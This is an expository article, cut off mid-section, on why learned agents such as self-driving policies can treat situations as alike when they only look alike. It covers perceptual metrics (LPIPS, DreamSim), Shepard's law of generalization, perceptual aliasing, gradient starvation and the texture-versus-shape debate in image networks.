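# When perceptual similarity diverges from consequence similarity in learned agents

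## What it means for two situations to be alike

Perceptual similarity is how alike two inputs look, as judged by people or by a measure fitted to people's judgments. Consequence similarity is how closely two situations match in the rewards and later situations that each action leads to. The two usually go together, since most things that look like a road will carry a car. When they differ, a system that learned from examples can apply what it learned in situations where it does not hold, or fail to apply it where it does.

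### From an observation to an action

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. For a self-driving car, an observation may be a single camera image, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number its designers chose to represent success. The car might receive a positive reward for progress along the route and a large penalty for a crash. Training tries to maximize the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a situation is the total the agent can expect from it.

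A camera image contains far more numbers than an agent needs for steering, so many agents work in two stages. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this design. An encoder φ turns the observation o into a representation φ(o), which is a much shorter list of numbers. The policy then computes the action from that list alone. In the survey's driving example, the list should keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians, and drop the colour of the buildings.

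Each list is a point in a space, so one can measure the distance between any two of them. Suppose that the output of the policy, π, changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then for any two observations

|π(φ(o₁)) − π(φ(o₂))| ≤ L · |φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)|

If the encoder gives two images the same list, the right-hand side is zero and the agent must respond to both in the same way, no matter how long the policy is trained, unless the encoder is trained too. If the lists are far apart, the inequality allows different actions but doesn't require them. What the policy learns at one point therefore carries over to nearby points automatically, but to distant points only through training examples. A policy can learn to switch sharply between two close points (L is then large), but it needs examples from both sides of the boundary.

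### Three road scenes

Scene A is an open road in bright sun. Scene B is the same road in rain at dusk, with dim lane markings and glare on the wet surface. Scene C is a wall across the road, printed with a full-size picture of scene A. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built this kind of obstacle in a driving simulator for *Fail2Drive*. Driving on is the right action in both A and B, although they look different. In C, which looks like A, driving on ends in a crash.

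Two situations are alike in appearance when their images have similar colours, edges and textures. They are alike in category when people would give the same name to what is there, such as "road", "wall" or "cone". They are alike in consequence when what happens next under each action is similar in both. Any of the three can hold without the others.

| Pair of situations | Appearance | Category | Consequence |
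|---|---|---|---|
| Open road in sun (A), same road in rain at dusk (B) | different | same | nearly the same |
| Open road in sun (A), wall with a picture of it (C) | alike | different | different |
| Trucks across both lanes, hay bales across both lanes | different | different | nearly the same |
| Cone in the car's own lane, cone in the next lane | alike | same | different |

Category is often used as a stand-in for consequence, but this fails in the last two rows. Even if an encoder classified every truck, bale and cone correctly, the policy would still have to learn to stop for trucks and bales, and to respond to a cone according to where it stands. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard closer to what a driver needs, under which two observations should get equivalent representations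 whenever the direction of the road and the positions of the other cars are the same, regardless of the clouds or the types of car.

The first row includes the word "nearly" because a wet road lengthens the braking distance, so the same press of the pedal leads to a slightly different place in B than in A. Consequence similarity is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it with bisimulation metrics, which define the distance between two states by the differences in their rewards and in the states that follow.

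Sharing a best action is not enough to make two situations alike, as a small example in Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) shows. Their agent moves left or right along a row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal beyond the last. Entering the goal gives a reward of 5,000, and each extra step of distance multiplies a position's value by 0.8, so position 5 has a value of 4,000 and position 2 has a value of 2,048. Moving right is best everywhere. Whitehead and Ballard then gave positions 2 and 5 the same internal state, so the learner could hold only one value for both, somewhere between the two true values. At position 3, stepping back now had a higher estimated value than stepping forward, because it led to a state that was often two steps from the goal. Even when the learner started with the best policy, it drifted away and kept switching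 between policies without settling. An agent that learns from value estimates therefore needs to distinguish positions where the best action is the same but its value differs.

### Wrong merging and wrong splitting

Wrong merging is treating two situations as alike when the same action has different consequences in them. An agent that merges A and C drives into the wall. Wrong splitting is treating two situations as different when every action has the same or nearly the same consequences in both. An agent that splits A from B learns to drive in the sun and then has to learn again in the rain.

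Wrong merging tends to do more harm than wrong splitting. The agent does in C what it does in A, smoothly and at speed, so nothing in its behaviour shows that the situation is unusual. Wrong merging is also harder to repair. By the inequality above, once the encoder has mapped two scenes to one list, further training of the policy cannot separate them, and the encoder itself has to change. Wrong splitting tends to make the agent less competent. The car hesitates or wanders in the rain, or its makers pay for a second set of training drives, but more data from scene B will usually repair the fault even if the encoder stays as it is.

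Both tendencies have exceptions. One group of test routes that Gerstenecker and colleagues built contains things that should make no difference, such as a construction cone in an adjacent lane. An agent that wrongly merges this cone with a cone in its own lane, and slows down for both, loses a few seconds. The error is nearly harmless, though it would not be if the agent swerved.

Splitting can be harmful in driving because a moving car has no neutral response. When a situation is far from everything in training, the policy still produces an action, which is often to keep driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the whole road in a driving simulator with trucks, vans or hay bales. TransFuser++, a driving model that combines a camera with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), lost the least performance of the four strongest learned models but still did not stop reliably.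 In one case it detected a vehicle ahead and planned to continue at full speed. Splitting is probably only part of the explanation, since the usual training data for this simulator rarely include stopping to wait at a fully blocked road. Still, applying a lesson about obstacles only to familiar ones can be as dangerous as applying it too widely. The harm in either case depends on which action the agent takes and whether that action is safe in the situation.

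### Shepard's law of generalization

The idea that likeness should rest on consequences is older than today's neural networks. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization, meant to hold for any intelligent creature. His example was a bird that has eaten one earthworm and meets another that looks slightly different. The bird can tell the two worms apart, but it has to judge from that one meal whether the second is also good to eat.

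Shepard assumed that objects come in kinds and that members of a kind share hidden properties, such as being edible or poisonous. Each kind occupies a region of the space in which the animal represents objects. Shepard called this a consequential region because everything inside it has the consequence in question. After finding one good worm, the bird knows that the region of good worms contains the point representing that worm, but not how large the region is or where its edges are. The chance that a second worm is good is then the chance that a region containing the first worm's point also contains the second's, which falls as the distance between the two points grows.

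In one dimension the calculation is short. An interval of length s that contains the first point also contains a point at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The animal has to average this over all the lengths that the interval might have. Suppose that, before any evidence, short intervals are more likely than long ones according to an exponential distribution with mean k. Long intervals have a better chance of catching the first point, which shifts the weights towards them, and the average comes out as

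g(d) = exp(−d/k)

where g(d) is the probability of extending the lesson to an object at distance d. At distance k the probability is about 37 per cent, and at twice that distance about 14 per cent. The exact choice of prior matters little. According to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, any reasonable assumption about the sizes of regions gives a curve close to an exponential, and the assumption that builds in the least prior information gives an exact one.

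Shepard found curves of this shape in the responses of pigeons to coloured light and in people's ratings of colours. Early tests like these used small sets of artificial stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extended the evidence to natural images, with 605,019 human judgments of similarity and generalization. Chater and Vitányi point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that nobody can observe psychological distance directly, so experimenters have to infer it from behaviour. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect the representation and compute the distances.

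Shepard and Kannappan also built the theory into a small network that works much like an encoder and a policy. Its twenty input units stand for twenty stimuli along a line, like tones of rising pitch. Layers of hidden units above them each respond to a range of neighbouring inputs, with wider ranges and weaker connections in the higher layers. When a response to stimulus 10 is rewarded, training strengthens the links from every active unit to that response. Stimulus 11 activates many of the same hidden units, so it produces much of the same response, while stimulus 18 activates few of them. The response fell off exponentially with distance, as the theory requires. When the rewarded stimuli were scattered among unrewarded ones, the network took longer to learn which stimuli were rewarded. This is the simplest form of the mismatch between appearance and consequence, in which neighbours on the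 line had different outcomes and the network wrongly applied what it learned about one stimulus to others nearby.

In a further run, training could also change the connections from the inputs to the hidden units. The network learned ten different responses in turn, each rewarded only for stimuli 10 to 14. It then learned a new response to stimulus 10 alone, and this response dropped more steeply at the edges of the 10-to-14 range than it had in the untrained network. The repeated rewards had moved the representations of stimuli on either side of each edge further apart. This change was much slower than learning the responses, which is a reason to expect an agent to act competently well before its representation reflects consequences.

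The law's usefulness to an animal depends on an assumption about the space. Shepard argued that natural selection had shaped the space so that the regions of real kinds were not, on average, squeezed or elongated in any direction, which makes nearness fair evidence of a shared consequence. A trained network doesn't inherit such a space. Its distances come from its training data and from what the training rewarded. If those never included a picture of a road on a wall, nothing has pushed scene C away from scene A.

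### Information that never arrives and information that gets lost

An agent can confuse two situations because its input is the same in both or because its encoder discards the difference, and the literature has used "perceptual aliasing" for both cases. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term for any overlap in which one internal state stands for several states of the world. They called it potentially "a blessing or a curse", because merging situations that are the same for the task shrinks the problem, but merging the wrong ones ruins the learning. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, used the term more narrowly, for situations that look the same in the immediate input but require different responses. His example is a robot that sees only forward and should back up if there is a battery charger behind it. No encoder can find the charger in the forward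 view. The narrower sense is more useful because the two kinds of confusion need different remedies.

When an agent's input lacks the information it needs, the agent has to get it elsewhere. Chrisman's robot keeps a predictive model that tracks what is out of view. Whitehead and Ballard's agent takes extra looks before it acts. Without such help, errors in valuing an ambiguous situation can spread to situations the agent can tell apart. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example. Two rooms, one with treasure and one with a tiger, have labelled doors and are completely dark inside. An agent without memory assigns a single value to "dark". If it then estimates the value of standing at each door from the value of what comes next, it values both doors equally, even though it can see the labels.

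The other fault lies in the encoder, which drops a distinction that the input contains. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes a learner that has this fault temporarily, by design. It starts with a few visual features, confuses many scenes, and adds features to tell them apart. Ordinary training may also produce the fault unintentionally. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) offers a hypothesis about how this happens when a network is trained only on its choice of action. If two situations have the same best action, the network's outputs for them become nearly identical, and nothing stops the encoder from making their representations nearly identical too. That would do damage in the row of seven positions.

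Whether the confusion in Scene C is perceptual aliasing, in Chrisman's sense, depends on the sensors. From a distance, a good enough print gives a single camera the same pixels as an open road, so the two are aliased. A lidar, however, detects a flat surface a few metres ahead. If a car with a lidar drives on regardless, its network received the information but did not use it, and adding another sensor would not by itself fix that.

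## How perceptual similarity is measured

A perceptual metric takes two images and returns a distance, which should be small if people would find the images alike and large if not. Engineers use these metrics to compare methods of image compression, train image generators, and limit how visible an attack on an image can be. The best-known metrics use a large vision network and are fitted to many thousands of human judgments of similarity. Agents often use similar networks as encoders, so these metrics give some evidence of which images an encoder will place close together.

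### Pixel distance

The simplest metric compares two images one pixel at a time. For images x and y, it squares the difference in brightness at each position i, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

d(x, y) = √ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a photograph of a picket fence contains a row of pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1).

| Row of pixels | Brightness values | Distance from the original |
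|---|---|---|
| Original fence | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fence moved by one pixel | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Plain grey | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ | √1.5 ≈ 1.22 |

By this measure, the fence is closer to a blank grey strip than to the same fence shifted by one pixel. A person would barely notice the shift but would certainly notice that the fence was gone.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested how well people detect small shifts in an image. They showed 30 people pairs of image patches, 256 pixels wide, and told them that one patch might be shifted. People called the patches the same in 80.7 per cent of responses when the shift was one pixel and 10 per cent when it was nine pixels, compared with 93.3 per cent when the patches were identical. Ghildyal and Liu then took sets of three images, an original and two distorted copies, and shifted both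 copies. On patches 64 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changed which copy was closer to the original by pixel distance in 12.3 per cent of the sets, and a three-pixel shift did so in 28.8 per cent. A driving agent could not rely on pixel distance, because the car's motion shifts every edge in the scene from one frame to the next.

### LPIPS

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which measures how similar two images are by comparing the activations each produces in a neural network. The network has usually been trained for another task, such as naming the object in a photograph.

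1. Run both images through the network and record the output of several layers (five for AlexNet, an early image classifier). Each layer's output is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. Each place in the list is a channel, which responds to a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge.
2. Scale every list to length 1, so that only the proportions between channels count.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
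4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕw − ŷˡ₀ₕw) ‖²

where ŷˡₕw and ŷˡ₀ₕw are the scaled lists for the two images at row h and column w of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) after scaling. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The list (6, 8) would count as identical to (3, 4).

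The weights are fitted to people's judgments of similarity. Zhang and colleagues took small patches of photographs, 64 pixels on each side, and made two distorted versions of each. Some distortions were traditional, such as blur, noise, colour changes, warping and JPEG compression, and others came from neural networks that restored or recoloured images. Workers on an online labour platform chose which of the two versions was closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The full dataset, called BAPPS, holds 484,000 judgments. The researchers kept the vision network fixed and added a small second network that predicted each choice from the two distances. They then adjusted the weights to make the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. For VGG, a larger classifier, this meant fitting only 1,472 weights.

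People often disagreed. If five people split four to one, a metric that sides with the majority scores 80 per cent, while a randomly chosen person scores only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent on average. Across all the test sets, the human score calculated this way was 73.9 per cent. Pixel distance scored 63.2 per cent, and three classification networks scored between 67.0 and 68.9 per cent before any fitting to the judgments. Networks with random weights did little better than the older metrics.

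Most of the agreement with people comes from what the network learned from its original task. On the output of real image-processing programs, fitting the channel weights raised agreement by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on human judgments helped on distortions like those in the training data, but the metric then transferred less well to the output of those programs.

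LPIPS is less sensitive than pixel distance to small shifts, but it is still affected by them. In Ghildyal and Liu's test on 64-pixel patches, a one-pixel shift reversed its ranking of the images in 6.8 per cent of the sets. They cut this to 3.5 per cent by changing how the network reduces the resolution of its grids. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found that a two-pixel shift lowered agreement with human choices by more than 7 points for two traditional metrics, and by almost nothing for metrics based on deep networks.

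### DreamSim and the NIGHTS judgments

BAPPS contains judgments about blur and noise in small patches, but none about whether two whole scenes have the same layout. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about larger differences for *DreamSim*. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make each set of three pictures from one short prompt naming a category. The pictures in a set show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third.

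The researchers wanted judgments that people make instantly and agree on. They started with 100,000 sets and ran ten rounds of voting, dropping any set as soon as someone disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains the 20,019 sets that each received at least six votes, all for the same picture in the set.

DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision models, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into one list for the whole image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Training penalizes the metric unless the picture people chose is closer than the other by a margin of at least 0.05:

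loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected picture − distance to chosen picture))

Fu and colleagues adjusted well under 1 per cent of each model's parameters this way. Tuning raised the three combined models' agreement with people on NIGHTS from 90.8 to 96.2 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the scores on BAPPS, because the voting had removed every set on which people disagreed from NIGHTS.

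Fu and colleagues also examined what affects DreamSim's distances. Replacing the foreground with noise changed its choices more than replacing the background did. On ordinary photographs, its choices depended more than LPIPS's did on people and distinct objects, and less on background such as sky and road. None of the metrics they compared, including DreamSim, tended to pick the picture with the more similar depth map, which records how far away each point in the scene is. A driver needs to know where the road goes and how far away things are, but DreamSim's distances respond weakly to these properties.

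### Metrics tuned to one kind of judgment

Tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with the BAPPS judgments but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset in which people compare objects of different categories. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of trade-off more widely. Its benchmark, UniSim-Bench, combines 25 datasets into seven tasks. The table gives average scores for four models that all start from the same version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The DreamSim column shows a single-network version, LIQE measures image quality, and UniSim is the benchmark team's own model, tuned on the first four tasks together.

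| Task | CLIP | DreamSim | LIQE | UniSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which image is closer to a reference image | 78.0 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Which image fits a text better | 70.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 75.8 |
| Which caption fits an image better | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| Which image has higher quality | 67.0 | 69.2 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| Which image is brighter, sharper or more colourful | 70.6 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 72.9 |
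| Which of three images is the odd one out | 71.3 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| Finding the matching images in a collection | 43.8 | 38.0 | 18.8 | 34.2 |

DreamSim and LIQE each improved on the task they were tuned for but scored below plain CLIP on several others. UniSim, which was tuned on four tasks at once, also scored well below CLIP on the tasks in the last two rows. The right answers in the odd-one-out task come from category labels rather than votes, so part of that drop reflects the difference between looking alike and belonging to the same category. But Ghazanfari and colleagues also found drops when a model tuned for one task was tested on a closely related one. For example, HPSv2, which was tuned to judge which image fits a text, did worse than its starting model at judging which text fits an image.

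People judge the similarity of the same images differently depending on which respect they are asked about. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) gathered about a million judgments in which people saw three images and picked the one that differed most in a stated respect, such as colour, pose, lighting or background. Two people agreed 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The metrics DreamSim and LPIPS agreed with people 50.5 and 46.2 per cent of the time. Neither metric takes the respect as an input, so each gives the same answer whichever respect is asked about. The researchers chose images that differed in several ways at once, which makes the gap between metrics and people larger than it would be for ordinary images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model that received both the images and the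 question, still reached only 58.4 per cent. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data came within 2.8 points of the human figure.

Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a smaller experiment, described in *CLPIPS*. They refitted a few of the weights in LPIPS to rankings by 20 people who had been trying to recreate target images, and LPIPS then agreed better with such rankings. The features inside a network can therefore support many different notions of similarity, depending on how they are weighted, and an agent needs the one that fits its task.

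### Fine-tuning vision models on human judgments

Training a vision model on human judgments might improve it for other purposes if those judgments emphasize useful properties of a scene. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several models on NIGHTS and compared them with the originals.

The tuned models were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which thing) in 16 of 20, and at estimating depth from a single image in 27 of 36. In a test of matching customers' photographs of clothes to shop pictures, a combination of three models put a correct picture first 23.4 per cent of the time after tuning, up from 13.5 per cent. The tuned models were mostly worse at classifying natural images. OpenCLIP lost between 1 and 7 points on each of seven standard datasets.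 Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning on NIGHTS makes a model group similar-looking pictures together even when they belong to different categories, which makes those categories harder to tell apart.

The kind of judgment also mattered. Tuning on the same number of examples from BAPPS had little effect on counting and matching clothes, and tuning on examples from THINGS made both worse. On the clothes test, the gains shrank after about a thousand training steps, but the models still did better than before tuning.

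The improvement in depth estimation is compatible with DreamSim's weak response to depth because the two experiments measure different things. Sundaram and colleagues trained an extra layer to read depth out of the representation, which shows that the representation contains depth information. Fu and colleagues measured whether the distance between whole images reflects depth, and found that it did not. An agent's policy could therefore learn to use depth if its training required it. Without such training, two scenes that differ mainly in depth may lie close together in the representation, and the agent may treat them alike.

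### Whether human judgments carry information about consequences

Shepard's argument about natural selection is one reason to think that perceptual similarity tracks similarity of consequences. The LPIPS results give this some support, since the outputs of networks trained to recognize objects, or to predict missing parts of images, came to agree with human similarity judgments without training on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity follows from learning to predict important structure in the world. The gains in counting and depth also fit this view, because the number of objects and their distance often affect what happens next.

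The most direct evidence concerns descriptions of actions rather than images. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant acts and asked people to rate how moral each act was and how similar the acts were to one another. A simulated agent then learned the moral ratings by trial and error. At each step it chose one of ten acts and received a reward close to the human rating of that act. The agent represented the acts with a fixed table of their similarities, which came from a language model.

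Such an agent generalizes by a simple rule. In the version that Wynn and colleagues analysed mathematically, its predicted ratings for new acts are

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the ratings of the acts it has tried, K the similarities among those acts, and K* the similarities between tried and new acts. If the agent has been penalized for stealing candy, it will expect a penalty for any act that K* marks as similar. An error in K* therefore carries over directly into a wrong prediction about an act the agent has never tried.

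The researchers repeated the experiment with similarity tables from many language models. The more closely a table matched people's similarity judgments, the higher the agent's average reward and the fewer immoral acts it chose, both while learning on 25 of the acts and when choosing among the 25 it had not seen. The pattern held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness, but not for judging how difficult a new act would be.

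These results show that people's judgments of similarity between acts help predict which acts people would condemn. They offer less support for perceptual metrics, because a person comparing two written acts compares their meanings, and probably their likely effects, while a person comparing two image patches for three seconds has no reason to think about effects. The comparison across language models is also a correlation, and the models with more human-like similarities may have been better in other ways.

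Wynn and colleagues ran a simulation in which they controlled the similarities directly. As they corrupted the table of similarities, the agent earned less reward and chose more harmful acts, until it did worse than a learner that used no similarities. But they built the uncorrupted table from the moral scores, so it measured consequence similarity by construction. The experiment therefore shows the value of representing the right consequences, whether or not people would judge the same acts alike. In a further control, the reward was the number of characters in each description, and human similarity was no longer the best guide, so how useful the similarities are depends on what the reward measures.

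### Agreement with people and the choice of action

The length experiment shows why no score on a perceptual test can establish that a metric separates situations that call for different actions. The score depends only on the images, the metric and people's votes. Two pictures of a road might differ only in whether a cone is in the car's lane or the next one. A driving agent has to tell them apart, while a program that counts cones should treat them as the same. The pictures, votes and score would be identical for both uses, so the score cannot be used to judge whether the metric suits either one.

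On some sets of images, a metric can match human similarity judgments perfectly while ranking the images opposite to their consequences. Suppose the reference picture shows the open road in sun (scene A), and the two options are the same road in rain at dusk (B) and the wall printed with a picture of the sunny road (C). People asked which option looks more like A would very likely choose C. A metric that agrees with them places the wall closer to the open road than the wet road is, and an agent that generalized by that distance would be more likely to drive into the wall than to drive in the rain.

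Agreement scores also ignore the size of distances. A metric that places two pictures at distances of 0.001 and 0.002 from the reference scores the same as one that places them at 0.1 and 0.9. The size of the gap matters, however, because a policy tends to choose nearly the same action for scenes that are very close together, even when they are in the right order.

The averaging step in LPIPS also gives little weight to small objects that matter. An 8-by-8-pixel traffic light covers about a thousandth of a 256-by-256-pixel image. Its change from green to red therefore adds roughly a thousandth as much to the distance as an equally strong change across the whole image would (somewhat more in the later layers, where each position draws on a wider area). A passing cloud could easily change the representation more than the light does.

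Showing that a metric separates such situations would require a different test. Researchers would label each pair of scenes by whether every available action has the same outcome in both, then check that the metric assigns larger distances to pairs with different outcomes than to pairs with the same outcomes, including pairs whose appearance suggests the opposite.

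## What trained networks treat as alike

The distances between inputs in an encoder depend on which cues it learned during training. Training images usually contain several cues that would each give the right answer every time, but training tends to settle on the one that reduces the error fastest. Situations that share this cue then end up close together, even when they differ in other ways that matter.

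### How training selects a cue

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Suppose a network has to decide whether the road ahead is clear or blocked, and two cues in every training image give the answer. One is the colour of a large area in the middle of the image, with strength 3. The other is a thin shadow where an obstacle meets the road, with strength 1. The network multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, so its score for the right answer is

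s = 3w₁ + w₂

and the probability it gives to the wrong answer is p = 1 / (1 + eˢ). Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, a training step of size η changes the weights by

Δw₁ = 3ηp and Δw₂ = ηp

Both weights start at zero. The weight for colour grows three times as fast as the weight for the shadow and multiplies a cue three times as strong, so colour always supplies nine tenths of the score. As the score rises, p shrinks and both weights grow more slowly. At a score of 5, p is 0.7 per cent and learning has almost ended. The table shows what the network has learned by then, and what it would have learned in the same time from images that contained only the shadow.

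| Training images | Test image | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Both cues agree | 5.0 | 99% in the right answer |
| Both cues | Shadow only | 0.5 | 62% in the right answer |
| Shadow only | Shadow only | 2.6 | 93% in the right answer |
| Both cues | Cues disagree | 4.0 | 98% in the answer that colour suggests |

The network had enough time to learn the shadow quite well but didn't, because colour had already removed the error that would have driven the learning. The last row resembles scene C, the wall printed with a picture of the road, where most of the image looks like a clear road and only a small detail indicates otherwise.

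*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where one cue appears in every example and another in only some. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to cues of different strength. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. They also trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made the classes separable by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this. Pezeshki and colleagues list "excessive invariance" among the consequences, meaning that the network fails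 to respond to changes that matter for the task, which in an agent would be wrong merging.

Networks can favour a strong cue over a more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it. Compared with the best possible use of both cues, their networks relied too heavily on a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time when it was 64 times stronger in the input than one that was right 90 per cent of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two cues, and a standard vision network favoured the larger shape even when it was less reliable. This may help to explain why image classifiers often rely on the background, which usually covers more of the picture than the object does.

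Gradient starvation is only part of the explanation, because some of the imbalance would remain if training continued until nothing more could be learned. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network that learns from clusters of examples by minimizing squared error. If the clusters lie in separate directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

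w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 0.5, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.09. With no variance, both would get a weight of 1. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed a remedy for starvation that penalizes large outputs, but Lim and colleagues showed that the common cue can still dominate when training includes this penalty. Collecting more rare examples would therefore help in a way that longer training on the same data would not.

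### Texture and shape

The best-known dispute about cue selection concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four CNNs that had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

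Texture was enough for much of the original ImageNet task. A network that could only use patches 9 pixels wide included the right label in its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network reached only 10 per cent when they trained and tested it on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time. The same design of network could learn to use either cue, depending on which one predicted the label in its training data.

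Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the design of the test. The "texture" in the mixed pictures also included colour and fragments of shape, and it covered a larger area than the shape because it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

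| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape. However, their tests did not disrupt shape and texture equally. By their own measures, smoothing of about this strength left roughly half of the texture, while shuffling the 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so the stronger disruption may explain part of the larger drop. But a network that relied on texture alone should have performed well on the shuffled pieces, which keep their texture, and the basic ResNet-50 did not.

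Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found more problems with the mixed-picture test. People often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. The standard score also depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers, so a network that recognizes 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognizes 80 and 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues built 6,000 images that each show a single cue, and recorded how highly each network ranked the right label among all possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the mixed pictures, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of larger vision models, preferred shape.

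These results undermine the idea that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture. They don't show which cue a network relies on when two cues conflict, because Kim and colleagues presented each cue separately. That question matters for an agent facing scene C, and the answer probably depends on the training data. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and many of those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

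### The odd-one-out study

Tests of texture and shape start with cues that researchers chose in advance. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) instead inferred which properties make objects seem alike from the choices of people and networks. In their task, people see pictures of three objects and pick the one that differs most from the other two. The human data came from 4.7 million existing judgments about 1,854 objects.

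The main network was VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet. For each set of three images, the researchers scored every pair by the dot product of the two images' outputs from the network's second-to-last layer. The highest-scoring pair counted as the most similar, and the third image was the odd one out. The researchers collected 20 million such choices, using 24,102 images of the same objects.

They then gave each object a list of weights, y, on a set of unknown dimensions, and adjusted the weights to predict the choices. In this model, the probability that objects i and j form the most similar pair in a set with k is

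P(i, j) = exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)]

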